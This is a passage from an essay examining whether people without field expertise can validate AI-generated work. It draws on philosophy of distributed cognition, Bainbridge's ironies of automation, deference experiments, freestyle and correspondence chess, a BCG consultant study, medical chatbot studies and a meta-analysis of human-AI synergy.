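Vaesen thinks this middle position fails. No single part of a watch tells the time, and likewise no single part of a cognitive system should do the whole system's job. The Hubble system captures data, sends them to Earth, presents them in a readable form and turns them into knowledge. If only the scientist can do the last step, the scientist alone does what the whole system was supposed to do. It is simpler to say that one system supplies data and another, the scientist, produces knowledge. Vaesen suggests keeping this traditional picture until distributed cognition explains something that the traditional picture cannot. Giere replied that Vaesen had misunderstood the parity principle.

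Vaesen describes a case that has since become realistic, in which the equipment does all the calculations and even writes a brilliant report on the age of the universe. On Giere's assumptions, there would still be no knowledge until a human scientist judged the report and approved it. Approval adds nothing if the person giving it can't judge the report, though that person might still know the answer through well-founded trust in the source, as in Hardwig's argument. So even if only humans can know things, that does not by itself mean a human expert must approve every result.

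Salomon defended individual thinking on different grounds in a 1993 chapter, *No Distribution without Individuals' Cognition*. He argued that people do some of their thinking alone and that some kinds of knowledge are hard to distribute. A theory of how a partnership changes also has to explain how its members change, because each person brings what they learned to the next round of joint work. This is a good objection to studying only the system, but it shows only that the members have to think and learn, not that they have to be experts in the field.

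### Who deserves credit for a correct answer?

In virtue epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge, a belief counts as knowledge only if its truth can be credited to the knower's own ability, so a lucky guess doesn't count. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on AI-generated science, uses Pritchard's version of this view. Pritchard compares a calculator to a witness that has no mind. The calculator gives the answer but may not show how it got there, whereas someone who does the sum by hand can see every step.

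Ability does not require expertise. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a visitor who arrives in Chicago, asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and gets correct directions. The visitor seems to know the way, although the passer-by deserves most of the credit. Pritchard therefore requires only that the knower deserve a significant part of the credit. The visitor chooses a sensible person to ask and would probably become suspicious if the directions were obviously wrong.

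Suppose three people ask an AI system about inheritance tax and copy down the same correct answer. The first would have copied any answer from any chatbot. They have a true belief but not knowledge, because their success owes almost nothing to their ability. The second has good evidence that this system is reliable on inheritance tax and knows which signs of trouble to look for, so they plausibly know the answer, much as the visitor knows the way. The third is a tax lawyer who works through the rules and confirms the answer. Only the lawyer shows an understanding of it and could readily say what would change if the deceased had lived abroad. Nobody could tell from the written answers which of the three people know the answer.

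Pritchard also argues that people cannot offload intellectual virtues such as humility, conscientiousness and persistence onto technology, because these virtues require motivation and effort. They influence how people use their other abilities, including when they trust a tool. But a person who has these virtues and lacks expertise might still need help to recognise a plausible error.

*Distributed cognitive agency in virtue epistemology* argues that the ability behind a success can include social and cultural practices, and that whether to credit an individual or something larger should depend on the situation. A tax office with no experts could earn credit for its accuracy if that accuracy comes from comparing answers from different sources and correcting the errors it finds, but not if the office has merely been lucky with its questions. Anyone who attributes knowledge to the office also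 has to explain why it isn't enough to say that a particular employee knows the answer with the office's help.

### The Chinese Room

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since a computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

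The systems reply holds that the person in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The system would then be entirely inside the person, who still would not understand Chinese.

The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that Searle's answer relies on the false principle that if a person can't do something, no part of the person can do it. Most people could not do the calculations by which their own visual system judges distance. Someone who had memorised the rulebook might therefore contain a system that understood Chinese, even though they didn't understand it themselves. This shows a gap in Searle's answer, but it doesn't prove that the system understands anything. The only reason the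 systems reply gives to think so is the quality of the answers, and Searle's point was that good answers are not enough to show understanding.

In most human-AI work, the person is like the people outside the room, who ask questions and receive answers. Any understanding inside the room belongs to the AI. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and argue that they meet key conditions in several theories of what it takes to represent the world. If AI systems do know and understand things, a person working with one is not an example of a system that knows more than all its members, because the AI is a member and has the expertise. The question is then whether the people can rely on it.

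### What is left to evidence

Both sides can accept that people and tools together do things that no person can do alone. Giere and Vaesen agree about how the equipment produces the Hubble pictures, though they disagree about who knows what the pictures show. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. The four tests define system-level mastery by what a system can do, so a system could have it even if Searle is right that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Anyone who thinks mastery must include conscious understanding will need another test, because scores on finished work can't show whether that understanding is present.

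Searle could assume that the answers would stay perfect, but a real system has to keep them that way. Like the tax clerks' instructions, the rulebook would go out of date as the language changed, and somebody or something that knows Chinese would have to update it. Whether an AI system can do this for people who lack expertise, and whether they would notice if it failed, depends on how good the system is and how their field checks its results. A machine can check some mathematical proofs, but most professional work has no check as decisive.

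## Does checking AI work require the expertise that AI replaces?

When no machine can check whether work is correct, a person usually has to judge it, and many researchers think that person must know the field. Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Research with AI?*, reviewed 40 articles on using language models in research and counted mentions of the skills needed. Subject expertise and oversight of the AI's output came first with 123 mentions, more than twice as many as anything else. This shows that the view is popular, but not that it is correct.

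If checking AI requires the expertise that AI replaces, the people who check it may gradually lose the ability to do so. People become experts largely by doing the work of their field, and AI now does a growing share of that work.

### Four premises

Lovett makes this worry into an argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems make some errors that look plausible, and surface validation lets these through.
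2. Catching them takes substantive validation, which requires internalised competence.
3. People gain internalised competence by doing the work of the field and struggling with it.
4. AI takes over that work, especially the work that beginners used to do.
5. So the more a profession relies on AI, the less able it becomes to check what AI produces.

Suppose an AI system drafts a lease with a well-written rent clause that the local courts do not enforce. A solicitor who has negotiated dozens of leases notices the problem, but a trainee who has always left the drafting to AI may not. In ten years, that trainee will be the supervisor who has to check such drafts.

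The validation tether consists of premises 1 and 2. Someone could accept it but reject the conclusion, for instance because they think people can learn a field without doing its routine work.

According to Lovett, studies have established that what people achieve with AI can differ from what they can do alone. Lovett describes the tether itself as "theoretically derived", with some indirect support, and says the prediction that each new generation of professionals will be worse at substantive validation still needs a direct test.

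### Bainbridge's control rooms

The argument is much older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. The operator of an automated plant watches the controls and, if something goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Taking over requires knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge held that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, and that those who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. The operators of automated plants at the time were former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would have no chance to build.

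Even watching the process can be difficult for an unskilled person. In some processes the correct reading changes over time, so the watcher needs either training or a display of the target values. Even a highly motivated person also cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are, much as the ship's observers read out bearings without thinking of them as directions.

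One of Bainbridge's ironies is awkward for Lovett. Companies often automate a decision because the computer makes it better than people do. Even an expert operator can't verify such decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear which to believe, since the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task, and more expertise would not necessarily make it possible.

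The comparison with office work is imperfect because a plant operator may have only seconds or minutes to act, while someone reading a draft contract can spend an afternoon on it, look up the law and call a colleague. Office work also depends much less on fast manual skills and on a feel for the current state of the process, which some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to acquire. But if people learn how a process behaves only by controlling it, they may also learn how contracts fail only by working on them.

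### How plausible errors get through

Plausible errors pass surface validation by definition, but it is unclear how common they are and who catches them. Lovett cites a 2025 survey by Niederhoffer and colleagues in which 40% of full-time employees reported receiving substantively flawed AI-generated work in the previous month. Those employees spent nearly two hours on average dealing with each case.

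Those errors got past the people who sent the work, but the recipients caught them. The survey could not count errors that nobody noticed, and it doesn't show whether the senders lacked the knowledge to find the flaws or just didn't look. In a Microsoft report that Lovett also cites, 60% of employees said they were confident enough in AI output not to check its accuracy routinely, which suggests that many people don't look.

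### Noticing an error and following it anyway

Lovett relies heavily on an experiment by the psychologists Vicente and Matute (2023), reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, to show that surface validation is inadequate. Participants were asked to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half learned that mostly dark samples were positive and mostly light ones negative, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who still could not classify at least five out of six samples after a second round of practice.

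A fictitious AI system then labelled each sample positive or negative. It mislabelled every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells and labelled all the others correctly.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. In the second, with 199 people recruited online, the researchers switched the AI off partway through. People who had worked with it then misclassified 18% of the misleading samples, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone throughout. In the third, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it.

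| Order in the third experiment | Misleading samples wrong, first half | Misleading samples wrong, second half |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% (with AI) | 33% (alone) |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% (alone) | 37% (with AI) |

Lovett stresses that 80.7% of participants detected errors in the AI's advice, yet continued to follow it. That figure comes from a question at the end of the third experiment. In the second experiment, 58% of the group with AI said they had noticed errors. Neither figure shows when people noticed the errors, or whether those who noticed were the ones who kept following the advice.

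Vicente and Matute taught every participant the rule, and people who started without the AI got only 7% of the misleading samples wrong. When the AI was introduced, the same people got 37% wrong. They can hardly have forgotten the rule at that moment, so they must have deferred to the AI or stopped looking closely. The results therefore point to a different explanation from Lovett's, which is that participants knew something was wrong but could not say what or why. The study is good evidence that people defer to AI. But Vicente and Matute deliberately chose a task on which prior expertise would have no influence, so the study can't show whether people without expertise miss errors that experts would catch.

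The people who started with the AI kept making its mistakes after it was turned off, which is harder to interpret. Vicente and Matute suggest that these people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. They see a sign of learning in how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The AI had never labelled such samples, but people who had worked with it tended to classify them the way it had classified the misleading ones. If they did learn a wrong rule, working with a faulty AI system can damage knowledge that a person had a few minutes earlier.

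Later experiments tested whether a warning helps. A warning doesn't teach people about tissue samples, so if it reduces their errors, missing knowledge was not the main cause. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While using the AI, these students misclassified 13% of the misleading samples, compared with 29% for students told nothing about its accuracy. Students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, misclassified 20%.

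A general warning that AI can be wrong also helped in a second experiment. In a third experiment, it barely helped while the AI was on, so people can evidently keep deferring to AI after being warned. The warned group got 32% wrong and the unwarned group 35%, compared with 4% for people who worked alone.

Lovett partly accepts this reading, writing elsewhere in the same paper that the participants treated the system as an authority and that substantive validation takes a readiness to question as well as knowledge. Readiness to question is a sensible addition, but it is the only part of the claim that the study supports. Experts also defer to algorithms. Vicente and Matute cite a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues in which an algorithm's biased advice strongly influenced both experts and non-experts deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies.

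So expertise does not guarantee that a person will catch an error. To find out whether it is necessary, researchers would have to give the same flawed work to people with different levels of expertise and ask them to find the mistakes. Hiding that an AI system produced the work would help, because then nobody could defer to it. Lovett proposes comparing how often people with different amounts of experience detect plausible errors, but reports no such comparison.

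### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Lovett also argues on theoretical grounds that substantive validation requires internalised competence. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can put into words. On Lovett's account, surface validation works on what an AI system can express, while substantive validation needs this tacit knowledge. For example, a doctor may sense that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest without being able to explain how they know.

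Polanyi's point is about what people can put into words, and a machine might acquire the same knowledge another way. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models inferred experts' tacit knowledge from the experts' actions, without relying on their explanations. The inferred knowledge helped with later decisions and with passing it on to other people. If this works in many fields, AI could supply some of the knowledge that Lovett expects only practice to provide.

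Defenders of the tether can reply that the models still had to learn from experts. The models may also be unable to learn some expert judgement. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes an argument by Collins and Thorne (2026) that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement they formed by talking in small, closed groups. Language models cannot currently join those conversations.

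But many substantive errors don't involve tacit knowledge. The clerks who sent out two hundred incorrect tax returns needed someone to tell them that the home-office rules had changed and what the new rules were. Polanyi's point supports the tether only for errors that no written rule would reveal. Nobody knows what share of professional errors those are.

### Can a person judge work they have never done?

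Peer reviewers assess experiments they have never run, and some sports coaches never played at a high level. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain such cases with the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field gained by talking with its practitioners. Nobody can learn to do the work this way, but Collins and Evans argue that a person can come to understand it well enough to make technical judgements as good as those of practitioners.

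Their main case comes from the own experience of Harry Collins, a sociologist who began a long study of gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. Barish said that the noise in a 40-metre prototype was already low enough for the project's purposes, and that the full-size instruments would gain the rest of the sensitivity from their four-kilometre length, a hundred times the prototype's.

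Collins, who was not a physicist, found a real gap in this expert's seemingly conclusive argument, building on the objections of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. He asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger instrument needed in order to have enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether power recycling could add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it could, but he considered such noise a matter of hard engineering work and not a fundamental problem.

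After nearly a decade in the field, Collins also passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from a physicist's. The test excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove signs of personal style.

If Collins and Evans are right, people can learn to judge a field's work without doing it, which contradicts Lovett's premise about where competence comes from. It does not contradict the premise that checking requires internalised competence, because Collins had spent years internalising his understanding. The practical difference is still large, because a profession that lost its junior jobs could perhaps train checkers through discussion and reviewing.

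Collins and Evans give several reasons for caution themselves. They call interactional expertise parasitical, because a person's fluency would fade or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. Their strongest claim is that such a person could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses only language, and they call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis and got into another heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

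They also warn that a clear explanation of science can make readers feel they understand it when they do not. This is a particular danger with AI systems, which explain almost anything fluently. Their evidence comes from long immersion among practitioners, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect from a few weeks of conversation with an AI system.

Some checking skills are not specific to any field. *Generativism* (Li and Zheng, 2026) cites research by Wineburg and McGrew in which even highly educated adults often misjudged unfamiliar websites unless they used the methods of professional fact-checkers. One such method is to leave a site and see what other sources say about it. Readers can use this to decide whether to trust a source, which is easier than finding the flaw in a particular calculation.

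### Does AI have to take over the work that teaches?

As Lovett says, whether AI takes over this work depends partly on how employers and workers choose to use it. People develop less expertise when AI gives them finished work, but using it may build expertise when they make their own attempt first and then have to question and justify the result.

*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues that fits this view. Among participants with access to AI, the 61% who mainly asked for direct solutions later did worse on their own than they had before. The 27% who asked for hints and clarification did better. Both groups had started at the same level. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

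Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. A law firm could have trainees draft every tenth lease themselves. Such practice costs money, and the need for it grows as the automation improves, because operators who rarely have to intervene get the least experience. Employers may not pay for it if they can hire people trained elsewhere, which could affect the supply of experts across the profession.

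### A few checkers, or none

One person can use an AI system while another checks its work. A company could have hundreds of employees who draft contracts with AI and four lawyers who review them. Lovett defines the tether as a dependence on the practitioner's own mastery, but later asks only that a "cadre of practitioners" have enough mastery to provide substantive validation for the profession. The second requirement allows most users to be non-experts.

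A defender can point out that AI may produce far more work than four lawyers can read. Somebody then has to decide which contracts they see, and users who can't recognise a plausible error will not know when to ask. The company could send the lawyers a random sample, or every contract above a certain value, which would catch some errors and miss others. Bainbridge adds that a supervisor whom an operator calls will be no help either if the supervisor is out of practice. Experts who only review may eventually need the same protection for their skills as everyone else. A company with four lawyers still has experts, so it is not an example of mastery without them.

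A more radical objection is that AI may become reliable enough to need no human checking. Lovett concedes that the argument assumes it will not. If AI became fully reliable, the problem would be lost jobs rather than lost expertise. Reliability also varies by task, so routine invoices could already need no expert checking while unusual mergers still do.

The defenders' best answer is that somebody has to establish that the system is reliable and notice if it stops being reliable when the field changes. They assume this takes experts. Critics can answer that mechanical and statistical checks, or simply a record of outcomes, might establish reliability without experts.

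### Two versions that survive

Not every user of AI needs internalised competence, because users can pass work to someone else. If interactional expertise is even roughly what Collins and Evans think it is, a checker doesn't need to have done the work either. Two other claims remain that evidence could support or refute.

The weak version is that at least someone in the system must have internalised competence. A few people might use it to design the checks, review samples and handle unusual cases, while everyone else works without it. This version would be false if a system passed the tests of reliability, adaptation, repair and renewal with no human expert anywhere in it, including at the AI company.

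The strong version is that someone with internalised competence must examine each piece of work in which an error would matter. If so, people without expertise will miss more of the errors that look plausible than competent practitioners will, however good their procedures are. If they match the practitioners by using checks that experts designed, the strong version is false, but the weak version could still be true.

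## Have people without expertise reached expert results with AI?

If a group of non-experts used AI and matched the experts, that would be evidence against the strong version of the validation tether. The most popular candidate is the pair of amateurs who won a chess tournament in 2005.

### Two amateurs in a grandmasters' tournament

In freestyle chess, a team can include any people and use any computers. In June 2005, the chess server Playchess hosted a freestyle tournament with a first prize of $10,000, and several grandmasters entered with computers and human helpers. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat the team of grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and another strong player by 2.5 points to 1.5 in the final.

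Cramton had a chess rating of 1685 and Stephen just under 1400. Some of the grandmasters had ratings about 1,000 points higher. Ratings predict what share of the points a player will win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(opponent's lead ÷ 400))

For a lead of 1,000 rating points, this comes to 1 ÷ 317, or about three points in a thousand games. Without computers, Cramton and Stephen would have had almost no chance.

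They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used several chess engines, which are programs that rate positions and recommend moves. In each position they picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner then explored different candidates. When one of them found a promising line, they looked at it together and compared the ratings from different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. A second engine partly served the same purpose as the navigators' third bearing, since a disagreement showed that something needed a closer look. But two engines with the same weakness would still have agreed on the same bad move.

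### Was it the process?

The former world champion Garry Kasparov drew an often-quoted conclusion from this result in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Kasparov had seen chess engines reduce a gap in skill before. In 1998 he beat the grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess, but a month later, when both had computers, they drew 3–3.

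The winners' own report supports only part of the lesson. They credit their way of choosing moves, but also extensive opening preparation, knowledge of chess databases and close knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. They say they could overcome the "horizon effect", in which an engine evaluates a position wrongly because the decisive event comes after the last move it has calculated.

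The third game of the final shows how much Cramton and Stephen relied on what they knew. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of games in Playchess's engine room. The pair looked up Dobrov's past games, guessed how he would reply and ordered their moves accordingly. On move 16, where White usually retreated a bishop, they pushed a pawn instead, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game months earlier. By then they had more time on the clock than at the start, because every move added 15 seconds and they already knew what to play. On move 23, nearly all the engines recommended a pawn move, but Cramton and Stephen moved their queen because they thought it would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square.

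Cramton and his partner were weak players only by the standard of unaided grandmasters. Cramton had played for about nine years and coached a school team. Two people who barely knew the rules might have followed the same procedure and played no better than the engines alone. The result still counts against the strong version in chess, because neither partner had anything like a grandmaster's internalised competence. But it is only one result, and they nearly lost an earlier match when they didn't have enough time to work out a complicated position.

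*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the results of 112 players in ordinary chess and in tournaments with engines, using data up to 2017. In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In 905 games where both sides could consult engines, the same rating advantage made almost no difference.

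A player's record in earlier engine-assisted games did matter. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning those games by 7.6 percentage points, and these records were unrelated to players' ordinary ratings. This looks like orchestration skill, which is a real competence because people differ in it and the differences last from one tournament to the next. Nobody seems to have described it well. Krakowski and colleagues also studied tournaments in which people only choose and tune an engine, and despite an extensive search they found no account of exactly how players add value there.

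The players in the sample had an average rating slightly above 1800, so most of them knew chess well. Among these players, greater chess skill stopped helping once everyone had an engine. The study doesn't show that a complete beginner could have competed.

### Teams against engines alone

Kasparov also claimed that the amateurs' approach beat a strong computer alone. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested this for freestyle teams in general in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate all the moves.

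The teams chose Stockfish's preferred move far more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. Regan also calculated how much each side's moves worsened its position on average, and on two versions of this measure the teams did slightly worse than the engines.

The best engine results came from one series of long test matches, some of which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move, so some of the engines' success may have come from extra time. Stockfish 4's evaluations are also rough, because it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move. People probably added something to the engines of 2005 to 2008, but how much depends on the measure. Because many teams included grandmasters, the comparison can't isolate what amateurs added.

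### When almost every game is a draw

Chess engines have become much stronger since then, and correspondence chess shows how this has affected what people contribute. Players have days per move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines.

The 32nd world correspondence chess championship final began in 2020 with 17 players. Of its 136 games, 119 were draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17, so the remaining 16 finalists played only four decisive games among themselves. The winner, Jon Edwards, won two games, one because of an opponent's clerical error, as he explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023).

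The 33rd final ended on 11 August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). None of the wins came from better play. They went to the ten players who had not finished their games against the former champion Aleksandr Dronov when he died, and those ten now share the title. The correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws in many tournaments at about 98% and describes a trial of a new scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draws.

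Edwards believes that people still contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes a 2017 win over Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards played a bishop move that engines rated as bad, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a knight. But when he entered the position that would arise four moves later, the engines found that White could sacrifice the bishop and win. Edwards had written a book about that kind of sacrifice, so he knew which position to have the engines analyze.

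Chess expertise clearly helped here, but engines have changed since 2017. Edwards writes that the newer ones, which use neural networks, have changed everything. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be to manoeuvre patiently towards a distant goal while the pawns stay fixed. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

Sceptics think the finalists are mostly copying Stockfish. Edwards calls it a fantasy that anyone with Stockfish on a laptop could draw with these players, and invites the sceptics to prove it. The draws fit both views, because they would occur whether the players added nothing or all added about the same amount. A better test would be to enter beginners who always play the engine's first choice. If they also drew their games, they would have reached an expert result without expertise, but the engine would deserve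 nearly all the credit.

### Consultants doing data science

Most professional work lacks the fixed rules and clear results of chess. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues (2024) tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on work outside their training. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

The experiment took place in March and April 2024. Half of the consultants could use ChatGPT with the GPT-4 model and had 15 to 20 minutes of training in prompting it. The others learned to use Google and websites that data scientists rely on. Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and 487 finished both. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

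- In the coding task, consultants wrote a program to clean and combine two sets of sales data and find the five top customers.
- In the statistics task, they looked for mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting who takes out a mortgage, and interpreted graphs.
- In the prediction task, they built a model of how predictable international football matches are.

The designers chose tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong if a consultant just handed them over. The scores below show how many percentage points each group fell short of the average data scientist.

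| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT, already comfortable with coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

On coding, the difference between consultants with ChatGPT and data scientists was small enough to be due to chance. This is the best evidence here that people with little training in a field can use AI to approach a professional's results. The statistics task partly tested substantive validation, and the consultants with ChatGPT did much better on it than those without, though not as well as the data scientists.

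The coding score gives credit for each correct step, but a mostly correct program is of little use to a client who wants to know the top five customers. Only five consultants with ChatGPT got the whole task right, and none did without it.

The consultants also had expert help that isn't reflected in their scores. The researchers gave them detailed guidelines on which data to clean and how, in order to test only whether they could write working code. In an ordinary job, knowing what to clean is much of the expertise. The gap between the consultants and the data scientists remained widest on the prediction task, where the consultants had to choose their own method.

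Everyone then worked without ChatGPT on five technical questions, such as the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Those who had used ChatGPT earlier did no better than the others. In Salomon's terms, the consultants showed an effect *with* the technology but no sign of an effect *of* it after a few hours.

Whether that matters depends on what an employer wants to measure. According to a commentary in Fortune (2024), businesses should increasingly treat the worker and the AI together as the unit of analysis, much as Hutchins treats a ship's crew and its instruments. But BCG's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, warned that employees may not know enough to check their work or notice when the tool is wrong. Wiles and colleagues suggest having someone with a deep understanding of data science oversee such teams, which would make the arrangement practical but also put an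 expert back in the system.

### Patients asking a chatbot

People can also do far worse than the AI they use. In a randomised study, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, report that chatbots working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), these people did no better than a control group without AI. An early version of the study appeared in 2025, so its chatbots are older than today's.

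Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the drop largely to users giving the chatbot incomplete or inaccurate information. Doctors learn to draw out the information they need. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

A correct answer can also go unused if the person doesn't recognise that it is correct. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some chatbots' answers to patients' questions clearly higher than others, while ten laypeople rated every chatbot's answers favourably. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result is what one would expect if the laypeople could check the answers only superficially.

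Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases. One opens with a patient who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later details reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin dose and is breathing oddly, which together suggest a dangerous complication. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Across all the cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

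Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the most important questions first. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice too early. But only one of the three models asked the patient with vomiting about illness or medication at the start, which was the decisive question in that case. The patients were scripted, and each case ran once per model and condition, so the test can't show how real patients would fare.

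*SymptomAI*, a Google study, involved many more people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users talked to one of five versions of a medical chatbot, assigned at random. All five were based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already an old model by the end of the study. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed them. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A chatbot's answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included one the user had received from a clinician.

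Two of the interviewing versions asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own. The difference in accuracy between these pairs was small enough to be due to chance, so a good interview helped even without a list of questions from experts. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, but they could not question the patients themselves.

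Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not the user's conclusion. Their result shows that AI can take over much of the information gathering. A patient with five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor, and a gap in expertise could still do harm there.

### What the successes had in common

Chess players have the advantage that the engine works from the same position they see, so they can't forget to mention a piece. The consultants likewise had complete data files and written instructions that they could pass on to ChatGPT. But a patient is the only source of most of the relevant information and may not know which parts matter. Someone with an upset stomach may not mention a skipped insulin dose because it seems unrelated.

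Feedback was also faster in the more successful cases. Cramton and Stephen could see within moments how several engines rated a move, and they knew the result of the game the same day. Faulty code often stops with an error message, though it can also run smoothly and produce wrong totals. The students in the wheel experiment also had quick feedback. By contrast, a patient who wrongly decides to stay at home may discover the mistake only by getting worse. These tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the success came from feedback.

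Skill at the process seems to take more than a little practice. After the BCG experiment, consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the others at predicting what it could do. They rated its chance of solving each of four problems 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did, though it could not solve any of them. One of the problems was to find the best next move in noughts and crosses. Success on their own tasks may have made them too optimistic. Cramton and Stephen had learned where their engines went wrong by playing many games, in which a mistaken judgement could stop them from winning.

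## Does the human's own skill still improve the combined result?

Most experiments on working with AI compare how people perform with and without it. A smaller number also test the AI on its own, and in those, adding a person often makes the result worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled both kinds in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and people with AI clearly outperformed people alone. But for the 171 results (from 54 experiments) that included a score for the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

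Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either does alone. A novice who copies every answer from an excellent AI system achieves augmentation, but the AI would have done just as well without the novice. Researchers have to find synergy to show that the person's skill improved on what the AI could do.

Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

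g ≈ (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If it were ten points on some test, the g of 0.53 that the analysis found against people alone would be a gain of 5.3 points. The g of −0.35 against the better of the two, the person or the AI alone, would be a loss of 3.5 points.

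Excluding the eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the loss to −0.20 but doesn't eliminate it. Results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The comparison is also demanding because it uses whichever partner turned out to be better in each experiment, while an employer has to choose beforehand.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new studies appear. When a model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 papers, it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

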